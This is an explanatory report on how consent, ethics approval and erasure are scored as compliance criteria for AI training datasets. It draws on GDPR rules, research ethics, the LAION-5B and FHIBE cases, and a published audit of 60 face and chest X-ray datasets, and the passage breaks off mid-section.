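# Consent, ethics approval and erasure as compliance criteria for AI training datasets

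## Datasets about people and the rules that apply to them

A training dataset is the collection of examples from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns. Many training datasets contain information about people, such as photographs of faces, chest X-rays, recorded speech and posts copied from the web. Researchers and companies have begun to rate these datasets for regulatory compliance using a rubric, a fixed list of criteria with rules for scoring each one and combining the scores. The three recurring criteria are whether the people in the data consented, whether an ethics board approved the collection, and whether a person can have their data corrected or removed. These criteria come from data protection law and research ethics, which developed separately.

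In 2022, a Californian artist who goes by the name Lapine uploaded a recent photograph of herself to a site that searches LAION-5B, a public dataset of about five billion links to web images with their captions. The search returned before-and-after pictures of her face that her surgeon had taken in 2013. According to Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022), she had authorised the pictures for the surgeon's private use only. He died in 2018, and she suspects that someone then took the files from his practice and put them online. Ars Technica's reporters found thousands of similar patient photographs in the dataset.

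Nobody at LAION, the German non-profit that publishes the dataset, had dealt with Lapine or her surgeon. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, explains that the team ran a script over Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The script kept an English-captioned image if CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text, gave the pair a similarity above 0.28. This score does not show where a picture came from or whether the person in it knows it was collected.

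Lapine's consent would seem to have been necessary, but LAION's team reasoned that website owners who do not ask crawlers to stay away consent to crawling. The team conceded that the people in the photographs might not have agreed to the upload. For ethics approval, the team wrote to the University of Washington's office for research on human subjects, which replied that the work needed no review because the data were public and the researchers did not intervene with the people depicted. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, found no serious issue.

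A friend of hers asked on LAION's chat server who could delete the pictures, and a LAION engineer advised asking the hosting website to take them down. LAION has a takedown form for personal data. In *Questions, answered*, it promises to remove verified entries from the repositories it controls, but it cannot remove them from past releases that circulate through file sharing. For the copies held by Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, the engineer could only suggest circulating a list of links that developers might choose to skip.

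### The terms of data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, defines *personal data* in Article 4(1) as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, whom it calls the *data subject*. The information need not include a name, as long as someone could identify the person from it, directly or by combining it with other information. LAION's team accept that face recognition may identify people in their dataset. The person must be alive, so Lapine is a data subject but her late surgeon no longer is. This definition looks likely to survive the current plans to amend the regulation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that member states had agreed a position on the amendments, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that they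 want to keep the existing definition. They have yet to negotiate with the European Parliament.

Under Article 4(7), the *controller* is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and is legally responsible for it. One photograph can have several controllers in turn: the surgeon's practice, the website, LAION, and each company that downloads the picture to train a model. LAION stresses that it distributes only links and captions, but it downloaded the pictures to compute the similarity scores before discarding them, and Article 4 counts collection as processing. The regulation applies even though Lapine lives in California, because Article 3 covers a controller established in the EU wherever its data subjects are.

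Every controller needs a *legal basis* for processing personal data. Article 6 lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and *legitimate interests*. To rely on legitimate interests, the controller must show that the processing is necessary for a purpose that the data subject's interests do not override. A dataset can therefore be lawful without consent if the controller has another legal basis.

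Article 9 prohibits the processing of *special category data* unless an extra condition applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Special category data covers health, ethnicity, religion and similar matters, as well as biometric data used to identify a person. A clinical photograph of a patient is very probably special category data from the start, while an ordinary portrait usually isn't unless someone runs face recognition on it.

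### The separate tradition of research ethics

Ethics approval has a different history. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them their diagnosis or treating them, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. When the study became public, Congress set up a national commission, which issued the Belmont Report in 1979. The report names three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, which means that researchers explain the study and people decide freely whether to take part. Beneficence requires weighing the risks to participants against the benefits. Justice requires choosing participants fairly, so that the burden does not fall on whoever is easiest to recruit. An ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB) checks a study's plan before the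 work begins.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) compares machine learning with drug trials. People in a drug trial must be told that the drug is experimental and must consent, and both an IRB and the Food and Drug Administration must review the design first. The paper identifies the GDPR as machine learning's closest legal counterpart to these safeguards. The comparison is fair in that both protect individuals from people who want something from them, but it is a misleading guide to what a dataset's makers have to do, because the two sets of rules apply to different people and impose different requirements.

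Data protection law began with concern about records rather than experiments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) traces it from fair information practices and the OECD's guidelines through the Council of Europe's Convention 108 and the EU's 1995 directive to the GDPR. The GDPR binds almost anyone who controls personal data, including banks, schools, universities and volunteer groups, whereas research ethics binds researchers, mostly through their employers and funders. Unpaid developers built LAION-5B, and the only ethics reviews they report happened because they wrote to a university and submitted a paper to a conference. A company that scrapes faces for a commercial product will often do neither.

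An ethics board mainly assesses whether a proposed study treats its participants acceptably, and it does so before the study starts. A controller must account for its purpose, its legal basis, who receives copies and how it handles objections from data subjects for as long as it holds the data. Ethics review and data protection law can lead to very different conclusions. The University of Washington's office ended its inquiry for two reasons, one of which was that the images were public. The GDPR still applies to public images, because a face on an open website is personal data and whoever collects it needs a legal basis.

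Research ethics and data protection law both include consent, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse. Research ethics normally requires consent, though a board may sometimes waive the requirement, while the GDPR treats it as one of six legal bases for processing personal data. A rubric that gives credit for board approval, consent and erasure therefore takes approval from research ethics and erasure from data protection law, and its consent criterion could come from either.

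### From datasheets to scores

Few people who make or choose datasets can work through these rules themselves. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 dataset curators from universities and industry and found that they worried about breaking laws they did not fully understand. One had hired an intellectual property lawyer to learn what the team could legally store, but many groups cannot afford a lawyer. A short list of checkable questions is an obvious substitute for that advice.

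A developer choosing between two face datasets wants the list for a quick comparison. A company that buys or licenses data becomes a controller for its own use of them, so its purchasing department wants to know about defects before it signs. An auditor who arrives later wants the same facts in a form that can be compared across many datasets. Conference reviewers have to judge new datasets in bulk. The NeurIPS instructions that *Spawrious* (2023) reproduces in its appendix require documentation with every new dataset but leave the format to the submitters. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that the major conferences lack standard, quantifiable criteria for judging submissions. It offers a rubric that its developers tried by hand on 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS datasets track. The rubric focuses on general data quality, with criteria such as originality and annotation method,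 more than on legal compliance.

The documents that came before the rubrics were descriptive. Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet stating its operating characteristics and test results. A dataset's makers answer several dozen questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and who maintains it. The questions include whether an ethics board reviewed the collection, whether the individuals received notice and consented, and whether those who consented can revoke their consent. Makers who report consent should also describe how they requested it and reproduce the exact language to which people agreed.

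Gebru and colleagues worded the datasheet questions to discourage yes/no answers, and they wrote that the questions are not a checklist and that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. An early draft had a section on legal and ethical considerations, but they saw product teams avoid its questions, so they dropped the section and spread the questions over the others. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced every question that asked explicitly about compliance with regulations with factual questions that bear on compliance but don't ask a dataset's makers for a legal judgement.

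Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2023) later scored datasets on the same questions in *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. They give one point each for institutional approval, subject consent and a facility for correction or expungement. They also extend the datasheet, in which Gebru and colleagues had asked about revocation only where people had consented. They add a question on whether people can have their data expunged regardless of consent, and another on whether the dataset follows applicable privacy laws, which is the kind of question the lawyers had advised removing.

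*AI Data Development* (Bahiru, Tibebu and Kakadiaris, 2025) introduces a scorecard, citing the lack of quantitative scoring in datasheets as one reason for it. The scorecard gives +1 if individuals consented and −1 if they did not, with no middle value, and it scores notice the same way. Revocation can also score 0, if a mechanism exists but is hard to reach. The scorecard then averages the criteria in each area and colours the result red, yellow or green.

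Scorecards are quicker to use than datasheets but lose detail. LAION's datasheet answers the question about consent in two sentences, giving one answer for website owners and another for the people in the pictures. A rater with a scorecard has to reduce this to +1 or −1, and users of the score see only that number. Ethical review is also hard to score. Bahiru and colleagues rate it by whether the makers followed comprehensive, some or no ethical guidelines, and a university's reply that no review was necessary does not clearly fit any of the three.

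### Documented, ethical, lawful

A dataset can be well documented, ethically collected or lawful without having either of the other two properties. It is well documented if a reader can find out how it was made and what is in it. It is ethically collected if its makers treated the people in it acceptably, by standards such as those of the Belmont Report. It is harder to call a dataset itself lawful, because lawfulness depends on who is processing the data, where and for what purpose. For example, a hospital may lawfully hold files that it could not lawfully publish.

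LAION-5B is the clearest example of documentation without consent. Its makers published a datasheet with 59 numbered entries, in which they state that nobody notified the individuals, that the data include sensitive content, and that no one should put a model into production with the dataset as it stands. These disclosures were candid but did not help Lapine. Human Rights Watch (2024) later found photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset, included without their consent, and confirmed that LAION had removed the ones it reported. After Stanford researchers discovered links to suspected child sexual abuse material, LAION issued a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), the cleaning removed 2,236 links by matching against lists of known illegal content. Such matching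 cannot find legal images used without their subjects' consent.

Careful collection does not guarantee lawfulness either. One of the curators whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed had worked on a clinical dataset, then learned that French privacy law did not permit its release. It is unclear from the interview whether an ethics board had approved the work, which weakens the example, but the curator was recruited for the study because they had tried to build a dataset fairly.

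Conversely, a dataset can be lawful even if nobody in it consented. Mittal and colleagues, who use consent as a criterion, acknowledge that its absence need not breach any rule. They note that the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not restrict the distribution of de-identified health data, from which the holder has removed identifiers to a legal standard. Compliance with HIPAA does not settle whether patients should have had a say in such sharing.

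A dataset can also meet a criterion and still score zero on it. Mittal and colleagues give zero for any criterion unless the dataset's paper, web page or GitHub page explicitly states that it is met. If a hospital had a signed consent form from every patient and an ethics board's approval letter, its dataset would still score zero for consent and approval until the hospital published those facts.

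## The three-point compliance score and the audit of 60 datasets

Mittal and colleagues give each dataset three separate scores: F for fairness, P for privacy and R for regulatory compliance. R is the simplest. It adds up three yes/no answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

R = institutional approval + subject consent + erasure facility

The raters searched by hand through what each dataset's makers had published, and counted a criterion as unmet if the material didn't address it. For the erasure criterion, they asked whether people can have their data deleted or corrected. Their recommendations use the phrase "and/or" between removing and correcting data, which suggests that either is enough to earn the point.

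The preprint lists fifteen rights and duties in the GDPR that could apply to datasets, including access to one's own data, the right to lodge a complaint, data portability, security and notification of breaches. Of these, R covers only consent, erasure and correction. Institutional approval, which comes from research ethics, is not on the list. The preprint mistakenly cites Article 12 as the source of the consent requirement. Article 12 is about how a controller informs data subjects and answers their requests, while consent appears in Articles 6 and 7.

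The raters admit that missing consent does not necessarily breach any rule. They use the criterion "for lack of a more subtle evaluation", and R does not record whether a controller has a legal basis other than consent. In their results, though, they drop this caveat and call most of the datasets non-compliant for scoring 0 or 1. R is a count of published safeguards, so a low R is a good reason to ask questions about a dataset, but it does not establish that anyone broke the law.

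### The fairness and privacy scores

F covers four characteristics of the people in a dataset: sex, skin tone, ethnicity and age. For each one, the raters multiply inclusivity by diversity. Inclusivity is the share of groups on a fixed list that appear in the dataset. The list for sex has three entries (male, female and other), so a dataset with only men and women has an inclusivity of 2/3. Diversity uses Shannon's index, a standard measure of how evenly a population divides into groups, and equals 1 when all the groups are the same size. A dataset with equal numbers of all six skin types gets 1 × 1 = 1 for skin tone. The equation printed in the preprint multiplies by one minus the diversity term, which would give this dataset 0, so the worked example is a more reliable guide to what the raters intended.

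They then add up to one point for the reliability of the labels. Self-reported labels earn 1, labels from a classifier earn 0.67, and labels from outside annotators who judged by appearance earn 0.33. For medical images, the label point depends on whether a medical professional provided or checked the annotations. The maximum F is 5. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that equal groups are a simplifying assumption, since a model may need more examples of a group it finds harder to process.

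P starts at 6 and loses a point for each of six kinds of revealing information in the annotations:

- names
- sensitive characteristics such as gender or race
- accessories such as hats and sunglasses
- objects such as credit cards or signatures
- locations
- medical conditions

A dataset loses no points for containing faces. DroneSURF, a dataset of faces filmed from drones, gets the full 6, and the preprint calls it perfectly privacy-preserving. That is hard to reconcile with the GDPR, under which a recognisable face is personal data whether or not anyone has labelled it.

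Labelling people's race or gender raises a dataset's fairness score (F) but lowers its privacy score (P), which the preprint calls the fairness-privacy paradox. Dataset makers could publish totals for each group instead of labelling every picture, but researchers need the individual labels to test a model for unequal error rates. The preprint does not resolve this conflict.

### Combining the scores

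To combine the three scores, the raters divide each by its maximum and take the mean:

Combined score = (F/5 + P/6 + R/3) / 3

The combined score is listed as a weighted average in the results table, although its three parts have equal weight. All 60 combined scores in the preprint match the formula. Two of the top three scores belong to Casual Conversations, which contains videos of paid actors, and UTKFace, which contains face photographs from the internet.

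| Dataset | F | P | R | F/5 | P/6 | R/3 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations | 1.5561 | 5 | 3 | 0.3112 | 0.8333 | 1.0000 | 0.7149 |
| UTKFace | 2.7062 | 5 | 1 | 0.5412 | 0.8333 | 0.3333 | 0.5693 |

Compliance makes up a third of the combined score, so each of its three points adds 0.111. A fairness point adds 0.067 and a privacy point 0.056, so a yes on consent raises the score as much as removing two kinds of revealing label. UTKFace has the highest fairness score in the audit, which adds 0.077 to its combined score relative to Casual Conversations, but its two missing compliance points lower it by 0.222.

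Adding a few sentences to a dataset's web page could therefore change its rank. FairFace has the second-highest fairness score (2.5357), but its R is 0 and its combined score is 0.4468. If its makers could truthfully state that they had ethics approval, consent and an erasure facility, its combined score would rise to 0.7801 and it would overtake Casual Conversations, with no change to its images.

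The order also depends on how the scores are combined. The raters plotted each face dataset using F, P and R as coordinates, and added an imaginary perfect dataset at 5, 6 and 3. UTKFace lies 3.20 units from the perfect dataset and Casual Conversations 3.59, so UTKFace ranks first by distance. Because the distance uses the raw scores, Casual Conversations' large shortfall in fairness adds more to its distance than the two missing compliance points add to UTKFace's. A clustering algorithm placed 32 of the 52 face datasets in one group, whose centre lies 5.20 units from the perfect dataset. UTKFace and Casual Conversations were the only datasets it left outside every group.

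### What earned the points

*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) introduces Casual Conversations, which the audit also calls the FB Fairness dataset. The researchers paid 3,011 adults in five US cities to talk on camera, and recorded about fifteen one-minute videos of each. The participants agreed to let their likeness be used to improve AI, and stated their own age and gender. Eight raters then judged their skin tone. This is strong evidence for the consent point, because the researchers dealt directly with every person in the data and asked their permission for the intended use.

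The makers also restrict the dataset to evaluation and forbid anyone to train a model with its labels, so the only perfect compliance score in the audit belongs to a dataset for testing models. It is also much smaller than web collections. A large company could hire 3,011 actors, but nobody could hire all the people in LAION-5B.

Facebook, now Meta, created Casual Conversations. Three of the audit's seven authors worked at Meta, and one of them, Cristian Canton Ferrer, had co-authored the dataset's paper. According to the preprint, faculty and students at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur ran the experiments, and the data stayed on the institute's servers. The overlap does not make the score wrong, and the 2021 paper does record the actors' permission. But the overlap is a reason to want the exact wording behind the points for approval and erasure, which the results table does not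 show because it gives only the total.

UTKFace's single point, by contrast, must be for erasure, because Mittal and colleagues name it as one of the datasets with a facility for expungement. AICIP, the research group that publishes the dataset, states on its web page that it collected all of the more than 20,000 images from the internet and that the original owners hold the copyright. It offers to remove any image at its owner's request.

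This reads as a copyright notice. A photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, and it is unclear whether AICIP would act on a request from someone who only appears in it. That person would also have trouble finding the picture, because the file names contain an estimated age, gender and race and the time of collection, but not the person's name. The page also invites reports of inaccurate labels, which could count as a route to correction. A strict rater might still have given UTKFace 0, which would lower its combined score from 0.5693 to 0.4582.

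Casual Conversations and UTKFace each have a facility that counts for one point, although the makers of Casual Conversations knew and paid their subjects and the makers of UTKFace never contacted theirs. Three yes/no answers can combine in eight ways, but R has only four values, and a dataset can score 1 in three ways. MORPH, a face dataset with gender labels from government-issued identity documents, also has an R of 1. Hazirbas and colleagues report that its makers had IRB approval, which probably earned it the point. A buyer who sees a 1 beside both UTKFace and MORPH cannot tell that an ethics board probably reviewed MORPH, while UTKFace's makers only offer to take pictures down.

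### What the audit found

The raters surveyed over 100 datasets and kept 60. The preprint gives the starting number inconsistently, first as a total of 100, then as more than 120 face datasets and about 20 chest X-ray datasets. The raters excluded datasets they could not download or obtain on request, datasets with fewer than 100 images, datasets their makers had withdrawn, and face datasets from before 2010.

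Leaving out withdrawn datasets probably raises the average, because makers often withdraw face datasets over complaints about consent. Leaving out datasets that the raters could not obtain may lower it, since some holders restrict access to protect the people in the data.

Photographs from a withdrawn dataset can also reappear in other datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of datasets for fairness research, traces the Racial Faces in the Wild and BUPT face datasets to MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs that Microsoft withdrew. The audit leaves out MS-Celeb-1M but still covers photographs from it, because it scores Racial Faces in the Wild and two BUPT datasets. All three get an R of 0.

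Just over half of the 60 datasets scored 0 for compliance:

| R | Face datasets | Chest X-ray datasets | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 4 | 31 |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mean compliance score is 0.58 out of 3. Mittal and colleagues write that 89% of the datasets scored 0 or 1 for compliance, but in their table it is 55 out of 60, or 92%. They also write that 91% scored 2 or less for fairness, but in the table it is 93%. Both of their percentages would fit a table of about 45 datasets, so they may come from an earlier draft. The differences are small and don't change the conclusion.

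The four datasets with an R of 2 are the 10k US Adult Faces Database, the Child Affective Face Set, LAOFIW and the Indian Institute of Science's face dataset. LAOFIW has a fairness score of 0, but its two compliance points and high privacy score give it a combined score of 0.5000, the sixth highest in the audit. The Indian Institute of Science's dataset ranks second with 0.5705, just ahead of UTKFace. With one fewer compliance point, it would score 0.4594.

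Fairness scores were also low, averaging 0.96 out of 5. Privacy scores were much higher, and the raters suggest this is because privacy standards have existed for some years and dataset makers may have worked with them in mind. A simpler explanation is that a dataset starts with all six privacy points and loses them only for what its annotations reveal, whereas it starts with no compliance points and its makers must publish evidence to earn each one. Caltech 10K Web Faces scores 0 for both fairness and compliance, but its 6 for privacy gives it a combined score of 0.3333.

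The journal version, *On responsible machine learning datasets emphasizing fairness, privacy and regulatory norms* (Mittal, Thakral and colleagues, 2024), reaches the same broad conclusion, reporting that the 60 datasets show "a universal susceptibility" to problems of fairness, privacy and compliance. "Universal" is a strong word for a sample of face photographs and chest X-rays, and it is hard to reconcile with the perfect R of Casual Conversations. It is accurate only if it means that no dataset had a perfect score on all three measures. The audit contains no text or speech datasets, so it cannot show how common consent is in them.

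### Chest X-rays

None of the eight chest X-ray datasets scored more than 1 for compliance:

| Dataset | F | P | R | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery County | 1.4164 | 4 | 1 | 0.4278 |
| Shenzhen | 1.3300 | 4 | 1 | 0.4220 |
| PadChest | 1.2094 | 4 | 1 | 0.4140 |
| BIMCV+ | 1.6556 | 3 | 1 | 0.3882 |
| RSNA Pneumonia Challenge | 1.1478 | 5 | 0 | 0.3543 |
| CheXpert | 1.5318 | 4 | 0 | 0.3243 |
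| ChestX-ray8 | 1.1740 | 4 | 0 | 0.3005 |
| COVID-19 Image Data Collection | 1.2922 | 3 | 0 | 0.2528 |

The low scores do not show that hospitals are careless with patients' data. The holders of these datasets de-identify the patients, so a US hospital could follow HIPAA's privacy rule exactly and still get 0 for consent. It might also struggle to earn the erasure point, because after removing the identifiers it may be unable to find a particular patient's scan. If an ethics board had approved the dataset, its R would then be 1, as high as that of any X-ray dataset in the audit.

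The privacy score has a similar limit. A dataset loses a point if it contains information about medical conditions, but a model needs that information to learn to recognise disease. The raters accept that medical datasets inherently reveal conditions. They also apply the same scale to collections from Maryland, Shenzhen and Alicante, where hospitals work under different laws, and give each collection one compliance point.

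A later rubric for medical imaging datasets gives partial credit. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a standard format for such datasets, assesses four large public ones on 22 dimensions. A dimension earns a full point if the information is present and machine-readable, and half a point if it exists only in another form, for example if a companion paper describes where the data came from but the dataset's files do not. Under R, a sentence in the paper is enough for a full point.

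The half point would make a hospital's score less dependent on where it published a statement. But *VIDS* uses "compliance" more narrowly, to refer to the information that the format itself organises. The dimensions include consistent file names, annotators' credentials and how closely annotators agree. A dataset could score well on these without giving patients any control over their scans.

### Photographs from the web

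Mittal and colleagues also report that a vast number of large computer vision datasets are collected from the web without any institutional approval. The makers often release these datasets under CC-BY licences, even when the people in the pictures have not consented. CC-BY is a Creative Commons licence through which a copyright holder lets anyone reuse a work as long as they credit its author. The preprint does not report how many of the 60 datasets fit this description.

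A photographer can license the copyright in a portrait but cannot consent on behalf of the person who sat for it, so the licence can mislead a developer who takes it as full permission. Zhao and colleagues warn dataset curators that a Creative Commons or royalty-free licence does not settle questions of privacy or consent. They recommend seeking informed consent through the established procedures for research with human subjects, or collecting pictures without people if the task allows it. The second option avoids the problem but does not work for developers who need faces.

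Web collections also make it difficult to give one answer about consent for a whole dataset. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examines CommonPool, a large collection of images and captions from the web, for signs that owners restrict the use of their material. The auditors checked image metadata, copyright notices and watermarks, among other places. The sets of restricted images they found with each method overlapped very little, so an auditor who used only one method would have missed most of what the others found.

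These restrictions express the wishes of whoever owns the material, which may differ from those of the person in the picture. Even so, the study shows that a yes/no answer leaves out a lot. Some owners in a single web dataset may have licensed their pictures freely while others watermarked theirs, but R gives the whole collection one value for consent, usually 0. That value is probably right for most web datasets, since nobody asked the subjects, but a developer who wants to remove the restricted images would have to check every picture.

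### Questions added to the datasheet

Mittal and colleagues add questions on expungement and privacy law to the datasheet, along with several whose answers the rubric uses directly. Dataset makers should state how many groups of people the dataset contains, how the images are divided among them and who supplied the labels, then calculate the fairness score themselves. They should also explain how they de-identified the data, if they did, and describe the demographic make-up of the people who collected and annotated it.

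Other added questions concern what happens after release. One is who bears responsibility if someone's rights are violated. Another is what rules apply to derivative datasets, including which kinds are allowed and how others may distribute them. MS-Celeb-1M shows why the question about derivatives is useful, because other researchers had already built new datasets from its photographs.

The extended datasheet also makes it easier to give inadequate answers. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset makers who report an ethical review to describe the process and its outcome and to link to supporting documents. In the preprint's version, makers only have to say whether a review took place. The preprint also drops the request for the exact wording people consented to. The shorter questions suit a rubric that records only yes or no, but a rater who receives only a yes has nothing to check it against.

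Two of the new questions are about trained models. The first is what happens to a model already trained on someone's data when that person requests expungement. The second is whether there is a mechanism to "extract" the data from trained models. "Extract" presumably means removing the data's influence, since the question follows the one about expungement, but it could also mean recovering a training picture from the model.

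The raters concede that few makers could answer either question satisfactorily. Removing data from a trained model requires machine unlearning, a family of methods that try to cancel the influence of chosen examples without retraining the model from scratch, and the raters describe these methods as far from perfect. They present their recommendations as a "north star", a standard to work towards that current technology may not meet. Neither answer affects R, because a dataset gets its erasure point if its makers will delete a photograph on request, even if every model trained on that photograph is unchanged.

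## What makes consent valid and how finely it can be scored

Mittal and colleagues give a dataset a point for consent if its makers state that the subjects agreed to the collection. Valid consent under the GDPR requires much more. Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, and Articles 7, 8 and 9 add conditions on proof, withdrawal, children and sensitive data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which includes the EU's national data protection authorities, considers consent invalid if any one of the elements is missing.

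The raters give the point without checking these conditions. The preprint mistakenly cites Article 12 for consent. It also lists Article 7, on the conditions for consent, and Article 8, on children, as separate rules, and neither affects the score.

### The GDPR's conditions

Consent is freely given if the person has a real choice. According to the EDPB, people lack one when an organisation bundles consent with terms they cannot negotiate, or when it has power over them, as an employer has over its staff. A professor has similar power over students she photographs for a face dataset. Even if they all sign, some may do so because they worry about their grades. The organisation must be able to show that people could refuse or withdraw without being worse off.

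Consent must also be specific to a purpose. If a controller has several purposes, people should be able to accept one and refuse another. The board considers "improving user experience" too vague a purpose. The Casual Conversations participants agreed to help improve AI, which looks broad by that standard, though the form they signed may have been more precise than the paper's description.

For consent to be informed, people need to know at least who the controller is and what it wants the data for. Article 7(2) adds that a written request for consent must be in plain language and stand apart from other matters, so a clause deep in a website's terms does not qualify. Under the board's full guidelines, a company that wants to rely on consent collected by someone else should be named in the original request. Makers of public datasets cannot name every such company because they cannot know who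 will download the data. A company that trains on such a dataset may therefore need its own legal basis, even if everyone in the pictures signed a valid form.

Unambiguous consent requires a statement or a clear action, so silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. By that test, LAION's argument that website owners consent by not blocking crawlers fails for the owners, and even more clearly for the people in their pictures.

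Article 7(1) requires the controller to prove consent, and a signed contract may not be enough. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Orange Romania, a telecoms company whose signed contracts stated that customers had agreed to let it keep copies of their identity documents. The court held that a contract did not prove consent if sales staff had ticked the relevant box before the customer signed. A dataset maker earns the point by writing "all subjects consented" on a web page, which is weaker evidence than Orange Romania's signed contracts.

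People may withdraw consent at any time, and Article 7(3) requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. A controller that collects consent with a click cannot require a notarised letter to withdraw it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.

The rule on children in Article 8 applies only to online services offered directly to a child. A parent must authorise consent if the child is under 16, or under a lower age set by the member state, which cannot be below 13. The rule does not cover a laboratory that photographs children, although the general conditions still apply. The Child Affective Face Set's compliance score does not show who agreed on the children's behalf.

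Consent to the use of special category data must be explicit under Article 9(2)(a), which means the person must make an express statement, such as by signing a form. Someone who poses for a photographer has clearly agreed to the photograph, but has not expressly agreed to let a company turn their face into a template for recognising them.

### Written releases and broad consent

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has stricter paperwork requirements than the GDPR but weaker protections for free choice. Before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, iris or fingerprint, it must tell that person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release, which since 2024 can be signed electronically. An employer may make signing a condition of the job, which a European authority would normally not accept as free consent. The act contains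 no right to withdraw consent, though the company must destroy the data once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. A dataset could therefore satisfy the Illinois act and fail the GDPR. It could also satisfy the GDPR and fail the Illinois act, for example if people gave explicit consent on camera but signed nothing.

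Consent to scientific research can be less specific. Recital 33 of the GDPR lets people consent to "certain areas of scientific research" because scientists often cannot name every purpose in advance. The EDPB calls this *broad consent* and expects researchers who rely on it to follow ethical standards and add safeguards that compensate for the vaguer purpose. With *dynamic consent*, researchers instead go back to people and ask about each project once they know what it is. Researchers can also combine the two. For example, a hospital might ask patients for consent to imaging research on lung disease and later contact them about particular studies.

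Dataset makers can use broad consent only if their work is scientific research. In draft guidelines from April 2026, the EDPB (2026) proposes six factors for deciding this:

- a methodical approach
- adherence to ethical standards
- results that others can verify and criticise
- independent, qualified researchers
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new

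The board presumes that a project with all six is research. If any is missing, the controller has to justify calling the project research. In one of the board's hypothetical examples, a start-up studies bias in generative AI with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. This counts as research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. A retailer that analyses its customers to plan its marketing does not qualify. A company that collects face data only to improve its own product looks more like the retailer, so it would need consent for a specific purpose or another legal basis.

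In the United States, the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, has allowed a form of broad consent since its 2017 revision. Researchers may ask people once for permission to store identifiable data and use them in later studies. They must describe in general terms what kinds of research may follow, and must normally warn people that they will not be told about each study. If someone refuses, an ethics board cannot later waive consent for the same use of their data. But the rule generally does not cover researchers who work only with data from which nobody can readily identify the subjects, so they need no consent under it.

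### When people agreed but the consent was not valid

The most common gap is probably between what people agreed to and how others later used their data. Lapine, for example, consented to her surgeon's photographs, but not to their inclusion in LAION-5B. Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of homes and families around the world, is a less obvious case because its makers asked for consent and documented how. However, in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) point out that the makers did not state AI development as a purpose, and found no indication that the subjects agreed to the processing of their biometric data. A rater who asks only whether people consented to the collection would have to answer yes for Dollar Street, despite these gaps.

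Payment can also undermine consent. Worldcoin, now called World, gives people cryptocurrency in return for iris scans. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court held that consent induced this way was invalid, and ordered the company behind the project to delete Kenyans' biometric data within seven days. Brazil's data protection authority had banned payment for the scans that January, reasoning that money could interfere with a free decision, especially among vulnerable people.

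Other regulators objected to different defects in Worldcoin. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning people there. She found that the consent form was not available in Chinese, and that scanner staff neither explained it nor checked that people understood it. She also considered ten years too long to keep the images for training AI models. In December 2024, the Bavarian authority, Worldcoin's lead supervisor under the GDPR, ruled that the project must obtain explicit consent for certain processing steps. Worldcoin appealed. Nearly everyone it scanned had agreed to something, so a yes/no question about whether people consented would not distinguish these defects from each other or from a sound consent process.

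Deception is harder to detect from documents. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that workers for a Google contractor, Randstad, had collected face scans from homeless people in Atlanta and from students, among others, for five-dollar gift cards. Google wanted more people with dark skin in the data for its phones' face unlock feature. An auditor would have found a signed agreement for each participant, but former workers said managers had told them to hurry people through the consent form and to describe the scan as a "selfie game". Google suspended the collection and said it was investigating.

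### What it took to build FHIBE

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI released in November 2025, is probably the most thorough attempt yet to meet the GDPR's conditions in a public image dataset. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony hired data vendors to recruit paid participants, who sent in pictures of themselves. A commercial ethics board, WCG, approved the project before collection began.

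According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), participants learned before joining what the pay range was, that Sony would publish their images and demographic details, and that strangers might misuse the pictures for catfishing or deepfakes. The form they signed was far more specific than a licence to use a photograph. It asked them to agree to the sharing of their facial, body and biometric information, to its use for stated purposes, and to its transfer to countries with weaker protection than their own.

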